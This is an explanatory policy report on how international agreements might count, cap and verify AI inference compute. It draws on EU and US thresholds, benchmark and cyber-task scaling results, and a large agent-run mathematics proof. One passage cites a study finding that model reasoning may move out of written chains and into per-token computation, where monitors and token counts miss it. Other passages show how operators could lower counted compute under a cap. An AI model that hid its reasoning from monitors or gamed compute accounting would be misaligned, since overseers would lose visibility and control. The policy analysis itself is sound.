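# Counting, Capping and Verifying Inference Compute in International AI Agreements

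## What inference compute is, and why agreements have centred on training

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs. Inference compute is the computation this takes, whether the outputs go to customers or stay inside the company that built the model. Training compute is the computation used to produce the model. Governments that have written rules about AI compute have mostly applied them to training. An agreement between states to limit inference would be a different kind of rule, and anyone drafting one needs to know what the computers do during training and during inference.

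A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The text is split into tokens, each often a word or part of one. During training, the model predicts the next token of some existing text, a program measures the error, and the weights shift slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Engineers call the prediction step a forward pass and the correction step a backward pass. This first phase, pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. A second phase, post-training, often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and their scores are used to adjust the weights. Running the finished model requires only forward passes. The model takes a prompt, generates one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

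Compute is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real-valued numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed, the number of such operations per second.) As a rule of thumb, training a "dense" large language model, which uses every parameter on every token, takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so training it takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Roughly two of the six operations are for the forward pass, so running that model takes about 7.6 billion FLOP per token. It would have to process around ten trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training.

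Commercial frontier systems usually end up using more compute for deployment than for training, according to Ord (2025) in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Ord considers a model of about GPT-4's level, with a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, and calculates that deployment overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers. The calculation leaves out the constants of six operations per parameter per token for training and two for inference. Including them raises the crossing point to about thirty billion answers, a difference that hardly matters for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

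The number of tokens used per task has risen since GPT-4. A reasoning model writes out its working in "reasoning tokens" before it answers. When OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts showing that accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose both with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more compute for answering each problem. OpenAI's later o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

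Agents multiply inference compute further. An agent is a model working in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and each turn of the loop is another call to the model. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) estimates that a single agentic task can take hundreds of calls, each with its own extended reasoning. Suppose a plain answer uses a thousand tokens. An agent that makes 300 calls of ten thousand tokens each uses three million, and a team of a hundred such agents working on one job uses three hundred million. How much this improves capability has to be measured, and it varies a great deal by task.

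### Why the rules attach to training

Training was convenient to regulate. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that frontier models used to come from a small number of very long training runs at a handful of laboratories, and regulators designed the rules around those runs. A frontier run needs many chips, preferably in one data centre, so it is hard to overlook. Such runs are rare, so few firms have to report them. Training also finishes before the public can use the model, which leaves regulators time to ask for tests. For some years, capability also rose with training compute predictably enough for regulators to use compute as a proxy for capability.

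The main threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks (European Commission, *General FAQ*), and must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), but can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

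The United States set its threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same figure alongside a revenue test. The federal AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models above 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That rule has also been withdrawn.

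The European threshold is becoming outdated even as a rule about training. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure dates from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

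### Inference in current law

Ansari compared the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the British code of practice for frontier AI, and found that none of them contains a duty that applies to inference. This is right about the thresholds themselves but needs some qualification for the law around them.

European rules already count some inference as training compute. The Act's recitals define training compute to include activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", so the Commission's guidelines tell developers to count the forward passes that generate private synthetic training data. Developers need not count model evaluations, although those are inference too. Where to draw this line is a hard question for any treaty. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, and Ord notes that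 the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. European law therefore makes inference a factor in judging a model but does not limit its quantity.

The nearest thing to a quantitative limit came from American export control in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant volumes of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau says it wants to keep those companies from using American chips to train advanced models, but its threshold is not specific to training. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),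 "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

A customer who runs models on those chips uses as much of this allowance as one who trains them. The rule therefore also restricts inference, apparently as a by-product, though it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. It still falls well short of an inference cap, because it governs chip exports, requires a licence where a cap would forbid, and allows a customer just under the limit to run its 760 chips continuously.

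### Ord's two kinds of inference scaling

According to Ord, whether training thresholds remain workable as inference grows depends on where developers use the extra compute. They can use it at deployment to answer requests, or during training, by letting a model think for a long time and then training a better model on its output.

Using more compute at deployment directly weakens the thresholds. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below either threshold, that performs like a 10^27 FLOP model when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute than usual. A user could apply an enormous increase to only a few important tasks. Ord also expects growth in inference to make other regulatory tools less effective, including monitoring the largest data centres, checking the identity of cloud customers and controlling chip exports, because inference is easier to spread over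 many sites than a training run.

Inference scaling has limits, though. If every task takes a hundred times more inference compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks, so fewer copies of a newly powerful model can run, and at a higher price. Existing techniques also plateau, after which more compute does not improve results.

Caparelli Piochi offers DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a real case of a model falling below the European training-compute threshold. Its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and it matched the reported performance of o1. This shows that a model under the threshold can reach what was then the frontier. It is weaker evidence that inference compute explains the result, because o1 is also a reasoning model, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of long reasoning from that of training that uses less compute.

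Ord does not conclude that governments should drop training thresholds. Heavily trained models also gain from extra inference, and the most capable systems will probably have plenty of both. Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, but admits that this would blur a clear rule. Now that long reasoning is a standard feature of leading models, the lower threshold might even make the higher one redundant. Caparelli Piochi would instead have developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call. That would help evaluators choose realistic test conditions, but it would reveal little about total use when an agent can make hundreds of calls.

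Extra inference during training has a different effect. The clearest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind began with a network that only guessed at good moves, and had it play 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search that consulted the network thousands of times. It then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and repeated the cycle. With search, the final system had a rating of about 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Its rating without search was still 3,055, the level of a professional. Much of the improvement from the extra inference was now in the weights, and using it took no extra compute.

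If developers can do the same with language models (in October 2025 Ord had seen no laboratory succeed at it), a training threshold still covers the resulting model, because this inference counts towards the training total. But Ord points out that European oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could get far with this method before anyone outside knew. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, give this some support, because they treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is unsettled whether a team of research agents fits that description.

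This second route matters as much as the first for an agreement on inference, because a limit that covered only customer use would miss all internal inference, including the research agents, evaluations and rollouts.

### Four jobs for an agreement

A training threshold applies to the total FLOP used in a training run, which is fixed once the run ends and can then be compared with the threshold. Inference continues for as long as anyone wants the model's output, so a limit on it has to cover a set period, such as a month, or apply to the capacity of the chips. Either kind of limit gives the parties four separate tasks. They have to count the chips and the inference they run. They have to attribute that inference by establishing where it was run and for which person, company or state. They have to set a cap at a level that restrains something they care about. Finally, they have to verify compliance,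 so that no party has to rely on the word of the operator, the body that runs the chips.

Success at one of these does not ensure success at the next. A treaty might allow each state 10^25 FLOP of inference a month. One state declares a single site with 20,000 H100s, and inspectors confirm the number. The operator reports that the chips average 30% of their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which makes about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month and appears to put the state over its limit. But half the work comes through a reseller in a third country that will not name its customers. If those customers are foreign, and the treaty counts use against the customer's state, the host state is at 0.77 × 10^25 FLOP and within its allowance. If they are domestic firms buying through an intermediary, the host state is in breach. Recounting the chips would not show which is the case.

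Even if the reseller opens its books and the customers turn out to be foreign, the 30% is still the operator's own figure. At 45%, the host state's half of the work would come to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, over the limit again, even with every chip and customer accounted for. And even if the 30% is accurate, a new model the following spring may do the same work with a tenth of the FLOP. The state could then run ten times as many research agents as the negotiators had in mind and still stay within the limit.

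## How much capability extra inference buys

A limit on inference is only worth negotiating if it takes away some capability that the parties worry about. An operator with half the compute can run half as many copies of a model. The effect on the quality of each copy's work is less obvious, and depends on the task, the model and how the operator uses the compute.

### Ways to use more compute on one task

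The most direct way to use extra inference compute is to let a model reason for longer or, if it is an agent, take more turns with its tools. It can then try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. Engineers call this serial scaling because each step builds on the one before. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so very long runs rely on "compaction", in which the model replaces the earlier part of the record with its own summary.

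Another way to use extra inference is to run the model on the same problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success and five hundred give 99%. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again. The method also needs a checker, such as a test suite for software or a program that verifies proofs. Without one, the right answer in a hundred is hard to pick out. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

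Search combines the two. A program branches out from a partial solution, scores the branches and extends the best ones, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go moves. This uses less compute on hopeless attempts, provided that the scores help predict which partial solutions will succeed. Operators can also run many agents in parallel that divide up the work, but the agents then use some of the compute to read each other's messages and duplicate each other's work.

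### Why gains follow the logarithm of compute

With all of these methods, performance usually rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this pattern in hacking exercises, where each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*).

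The likely reason is that tasks differ enormously in how much compute they need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A task that takes a person ten times as long took an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, climbs faster than that, so these figures are only good to an order of magnitude.)

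In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 need between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, 20 more need up to a million, and another 20 need up to ten million. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds 20 points, but the third increase takes a hundred times as many tokens as the first. Repeated sampling produces the same pattern if the chance of success on one attempt varies across tasks by orders of magnitude, since n attempts mostly solve the tasks where that chance is at least 1/n. The straight line must eventually end, because a score cannot pass 100% and at some point the remaining tasks are beyond the model at any budget.

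### What a tenfold cut would cost

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a curve for estimating how much capability extra inference adds. The team, mostly at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Each model attempted each problem ten times, and in half of those runs it received feedback after every submission on whether its answer was right. When the budget rose from one million to ten million tokens per run, the average score rose by 11.7 percentage points.

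If the score follows a + b × log10(tokens), then b is 11.7 over this range. Doubling the token budget adds 11.7 × 0.301, or about 3.5 points, and halving it subtracts the same amount. Cutting it from ten million tokens to one million lowers the score by 11.7 points. The estimate is rough because it rests on only twelve problems, each worth 8.3 points. The stated margin is ±11.0, almost as large as the 11.7-point gain.

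An operator under a cap on total inference could still avoid that loss on its most important problems. Suppose a laboratory has an allowance of a billion tokens a month, and its model solves 40% of such problems with ten million tokens each and 28.3% with one million. It can attempt 100 problems at the larger budget and solve 40, or attempt 1,000 at the smaller budget and solve 283. If its allowance is cut tenfold, it can still give ten million tokens to each of ten problems and have a 40% chance on each, but it has no tokens left for the other ninety. A cap on the total therefore mainly reduces how many hard problems an operator can work on, and reduces its odds on its top priorities only if the cap is very tight.

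### Measurements across subjects

McFadyen and colleagues ran the same experiment on other benchmarks, each time raising the budget above what evaluators typically use. The gains look very uneven, partly because some budgets grew far more than others. The last column of the table corrects for this by converting each gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the curve is logarithmic over the range.

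| Benchmark | Tokens per run | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
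| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat in the third column only because the budget grew by about a third. All six models were still improving on it at ten million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro does level off, but at budgets that were already large. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On longer software projects, extra tokens keep helping at larger budgets. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

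HealthBench is the clear exception, with more than 600 times the tokens making almost no difference. Models have difficulty checking their own medical advice. The scoring method also matters, because McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best submission, even if the model could not have known which one that was. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. A government using these curves to judge a cap should therefore ask whether the activity it fears gives a model a reliable way to check its work. However, the team used only simple methods, and a developer with software built for one kind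 of task might get more out of the same tokens.

Researchers test newer models differently, by changing the "reasoning effort" setting that developers offer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers in all. Going from low to high effort raised the pass rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1% to 80.5% and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35.3% to 67.6%. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points at low effort, and Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed.

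Most of the improvement comes from the first portion of reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, passed 8% of the groups with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort alone achieved 78% of that improvement. At every setting the models nearly always got at least one of the sixteen answers right, so on these easy questions the extra reasoning made them more consistent. Consistency matters for agents because an agent that makes 300 calls and gets each one right 99% of the time completes all 300 without an error only 5% of the time.

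### Cyber tasks

Hacking is the best-measured field that governments have an obvious reason to want to limit. In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested agents on their private tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released since November 2025 benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

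Longer attacks show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute, with no sign of a plateau. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, one of its simulated networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

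AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

These budgets are large for an evaluation but small for a state. The average 50-million-token run cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token, at two FLOP per parameter, such a run takes about 10^20 FLOP. The national allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month from the earlier example would cover 100,000 such runs. A cap at that level could only limit a campaign against a very large number of targets, or one in which each target took many attempts. It would not prevent an individual intrusion.

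### Exchanging training compute for inference

Another way to measure the value of inference is by how much training it replaces. Ord relies on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI, which found that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

At the favourable end of the range, a hundredfold increase in inference makes up for a hundredfold cut in training. At the unfavourable end, where each tenfold increase in inference replaces only a factor of three in training, the same cut requires about 15,000 times as much inference, which is probably past the point where the gains level off. Ansari also mentions a hundredfold saving in training compute, but the figure is an illustration, not a measurement, like Ord's example of the 10^24 FLOP model. Snell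 and colleagues' 2024 work is the usual historical reference. Caparelli Piochi repeats its best-known type of result, in which a small model with long reasoning beats one fourteen times its size.

All these figures are too old to use for setting a treaty's numbers. The 2023 estimate predates reasoning models, and developers have since trained models specifically to make use of long reasoning, which changes how much training compute a given amount of inference can replace. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models they tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earliest, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Across most of the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, but on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the team found no significant reduction in the number of tokens they needed. Training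 and inference are therefore partly substitutes and partly complements, because a better model can gain more from each additional token.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The most striking public case of concentrated inference is OpenAI's work in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. GPT-6 Astra then took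 another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. The Navier–Stokes total works out to about 41 tokens per agent per second, a believable speed. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The agents ran on a stronger, unreleased model, whose real cost OpenAI has not disclosed.

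No chip count or FLOP figure is public, so these estimates are rough. If the model used a trillion parameters per token, writing 130 billion tokens took 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 2,800 H100s running for 88 hours at 30% of peak speed, or 28,000 at 3%, since chips that generate text one token at a time often run far below their peak. The agents also had to read each other's messages and their own notes. If they read ten tokens for every one they wrote, and the system processed all of them afresh, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Even that would use less than a third of a national allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month. These numbers could be much too high or too low, depending on the true parameter count, but a cap would have to be far tighter than 10^25 FLOP a month to rule out a project of this kind.

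It is hard to tell how much the 10,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with fewer agents or a weaker model. The company started the project partly because its new model had made a sudden jump in performance, and it moved the agents to an even newer version during the run. Staff also steered the work by assigning separate groups to prove and disprove the statement, passing useful ideas between groups, and shifting agents from other problems once one approach looked promising. That approach came from a smaller effort in which nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. They took about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. Perhaps 1,000 agents would have been enough for the larger problem, or would have found the proof a few weeks later.

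### Where extra inference adds little

A month later, OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical results that used far less concentrated compute. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. It also reports that most results took an average of about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute".

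This is good evidence that a strong enough model can do research-level mathematics without a huge team of agents, but weaker evidence that inference hardly matters. "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute" is not a standard unit, but at the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents, three hours of reasoning would use about 440,000 tokens, hundreds of times more than a plain answer. The results are also the successes from a much larger batch, and the problems that one agent did not solve may be the ones where a larger budget would have helped. Still, a cap loose enough for ordinary commercial service would allow thousands of such runs.

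Longer reasoning hardly helps on some tasks. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its pass rate on mathematical and rule-following questions fell 42.4 points, from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its pass rate on questions about images fell only 3.1 points, from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across the 18 models in the main test, visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. A model that misreads a picture will reason from the wrong facts no matter how long it continues. Better training on images would presumably help more with these questions than any amount of inference.

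Pre-training can also reduce the need to write reasoning out. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without any written steps. This ability improved as the models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. The study was about how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, and its results don't show how many tokens a better model saves. But they suggest a weakness in any limit based on tokens, because some work that a model now does in a long written chain may move inside the computation for each token, where it doesn't add to the count.

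Strong models may need little written reasoning for simple tasks, but taking that little away can still lower their scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam while writing an average of 204 reasoning tokens. At low effort, it and two other recent models lost between 18 and 20 points.

### Which tasks a limit would restrain

AISI has also measured how fast hacking ability grows at a fixed token budget, which lets us compare the effect of cutting inference with that of better models. At 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of leading models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Using twenty times as many tokens raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress. If the horizon grows smoothly between the two budgets, a tenfold cut in tokens per task sets an attacker back by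 about ten months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the trend by a wide margin, so the delay may now be shorter. A fixed cap on inference thus delays attackers on any given task, and falling costs shorten that delay further.

On tasks at the edge of what models can do, however, better models also gain more from large budgets. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A stronger model can solve last year's hard problems despite the cap, but it also brings new problems within reach for which a large budget matters.

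A limit on inference compute would reduce capability most in long, difficult work where an agent can check its progress, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, building large programs and proving theorems. AI research may belong in this group, since much of it is programming, but none of these benchmarks measures it directly. A limit would have little effect on the quality of medical advice or image recognition, where extra inference soon stops helping and better training matters much more. It would still restrict how many patients an operator could serve or how many images it could process.

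Whether a cap is worth having also depends on what the parties fear. If they fear one exceptional result, such as a single break-in or scientific breakthrough, a national total offers little protection, because a state can put its whole allowance into that one project. The case for a cap is stronger if they fear volume, such as attacks on thousands of networks at once or an automated research staff working on thousands of problems around the clock. An operator can choose some of those tasks to receive a large budget, but not all of them.

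## Choosing what to count: operations, tokens, chip-hours or energy

A cap on the volume of inference needs a unit, and at least six are in everyday use. Regulators count FLOP for training runs, and chipmakers advertise speed in FLOP/s. AI companies bill by the token, cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, electricity meters record energy, and accountants record money. All six usually rise when an operator runs more inference. But they diverge when an operator produces the same text in a different way, and a party under a cap would have good reason to look for such ways.

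### From tokens to FLOP

Inference takes two FLOP per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. In a sparse model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these "active" ones count. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026), a study of small language models, applies the rule this way to its experiments. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An inspector who used the total would overstate the compute tenfold. Developers of closed models rarely publish either the total or the active parameter count.

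The rule covers tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, but it leaves out most of the cost of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones in its context. That cost grows with the length of the context. The European Commission accepts the training version of the rule as long as the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Any commercial language model would pass this test, since even a million-token context calls for only 83,000 parameters. It looks like a slip. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites uses the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. On their count, the cost per token in a standard dense model is roughly

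2P × (1 + n / 12w)

where P is the number of parameters, n the number of tokens in the context and w the width. If the width is 10,000, a context of 120,000 tokens doubles the cost per token, and a context of a million makes it about nine times as high. Many newer models use cheaper forms of attention, so the real figure depends on the design. Agents often work with long contexts, so the simple rule is least accurate for the kind of work that a cap would probably be meant to restrain.

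### Converting a limit into chips and tokens

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which an AI system may run. That is the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s, each running at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the ceiling works out to 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, enough for 10 million simultaneous streams of text at 50 tokens a second each.

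No operator gets peak speed out of its chips. In its worked examples for training, the Commission assumes that chips average 50% of their peak speed. At that rate, it takes about 200,000 H100s to perform 10^20 operations a second. But if a treaty defined the limit by the chips' peak speed, the operator could have only 100,000 of them, and they would generate 250 million tokens a second, or 5 million streams. The treaty would have to state whether its limit applies to peak speed or to the operations actually performed.

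Inference can run at well below 50% of a chip's peak speed, mostly because the chips have to read every active weight from memory to write each token. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights. For a single stream, it performs only two operations with each weight, which is 0.3% of its peak speed. Operators therefore serve many streams at once, in a batch, so that the chip uses each weight many times per read. A batch of 30 streams can reach at most about 10% of peak. Sparse models need even bigger batches because different streams use different parameters. At 10% of peak, performing 10^20 operations a second would take about a million H100s, and 100,000 H100s would serve only a million streams.

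### Precision, caching and idle chips

Chips compute faster with numbers that use fewer bits. An H100's peak speed doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and newer chips can also use 4-bit ones. The Commission tells developers to count operations equally, whatever their precision. Under this rule, an operator that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reports the same FLOP per token but needs about half the chips.

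The effect of a limit on peak speed depends on which numerical precision the negotiators had in mind. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so one B200 counts as ten H100s. At 16 bits, a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100. The factor of ten makes sense if the H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit ones. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow an operator about 10,000 B200s if speed is measured at 4 bits, and about 44,000 if it is measured at 16 bits. The American export-control measure largely avoids this problem because it adjusts for bit length, giving an H100 the same score at 16 bits as at 8.

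Caching causes a similar problem for tokens. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a model, writes 2,000 tokens in each, and starts each call by rereading everything it has written so far. In total, it writes 200,000 tokens and reads 9.9 million. If the operator stores the intermediate results from earlier calls, the chips don't have to process the old text again. By the two-FLOP rule, the compute for a model with 100 billion active parameters then falls from about 2 × 10^18 FLOP to 4 × 10^16, a factor of fifty. With or without caching, a log of every token sent or received shows 10.1 million, and a log of written tokens shows 200,000. A usable token record therefore has to list written tokens, newly read tokens and cached tokens separately.

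A token cap counts a token from a small model the same as one from a model a hundred times larger, so it would push operators towards larger models that do more computation per token. Weighting each token by the model's active parameters fixes this, but the result is an estimate of FLOP and has the same weaknesses.

The table gives the effect on each count when an operator produces the same text on the same type of chip.

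| Unit | Shorter numbers | Caching | Sparse model | Larger batches | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed | No change | Falls | Falls | No change | Left out |
| Peak FLOP/s of installed chips | Depends on the precision in the treaty | No change | No change | No change | Counted in full |
| Tokens | No change | Depends on whether cached tokens count | No change | No change | Left out |
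| H100-equivalent hours in use | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Left out |
| Energy | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Partly counted |
| Money | Falls if the seller passes on the saving | Same | Same | Same | Included in the price |

### Chip-hours, energy and money

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose, in chip-hours, how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses. A company would log the GPU-hours of each workload (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models), with the chip type and the time. For inference, it would also log the model and the number of tokens. It would then convert the GPU-hours into H100-equivalents and publish its conversion ratios, perhaps every two weeks. The company would report idle chips on a separate line, which covers spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Idle chips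 make up 7% of the total in the paper's hypothetical example.

An advantage of chip-hours is that the number of chips sets a ceiling on them. A site with 20,000 H100s cannot use more than 14.4 million H100-hours in a 30-day month, whatever its operator reports. Tokens have no comparable ceiling, because the number produced depends on the model and the software. But better software gets more tokens out of each chip-hour, so a fixed cap on chip-hours allows more inference over time. Parties could also dispute how to convert between types of chip. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s if both are compared at 16 bits, and about 4.5 if each is compared at its shortest number format.

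Energy is an attractive measure because sites already have electricity meters. At Nvidia's rating of up to 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. But different devices use different amounts of power for the same computation, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). Newer chips do more computation per unit of energy, so an operator could replace its chips and expand while staying within an energy cap. A cap would also favour cold countries, where cooling takes less energy. Aguirre asks companies to estimate the energy and money used to produce each output, but only as a supplement to FLOP. European regulators do not seem to consider energy reporting urgent. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note set aside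 energy reporting and listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

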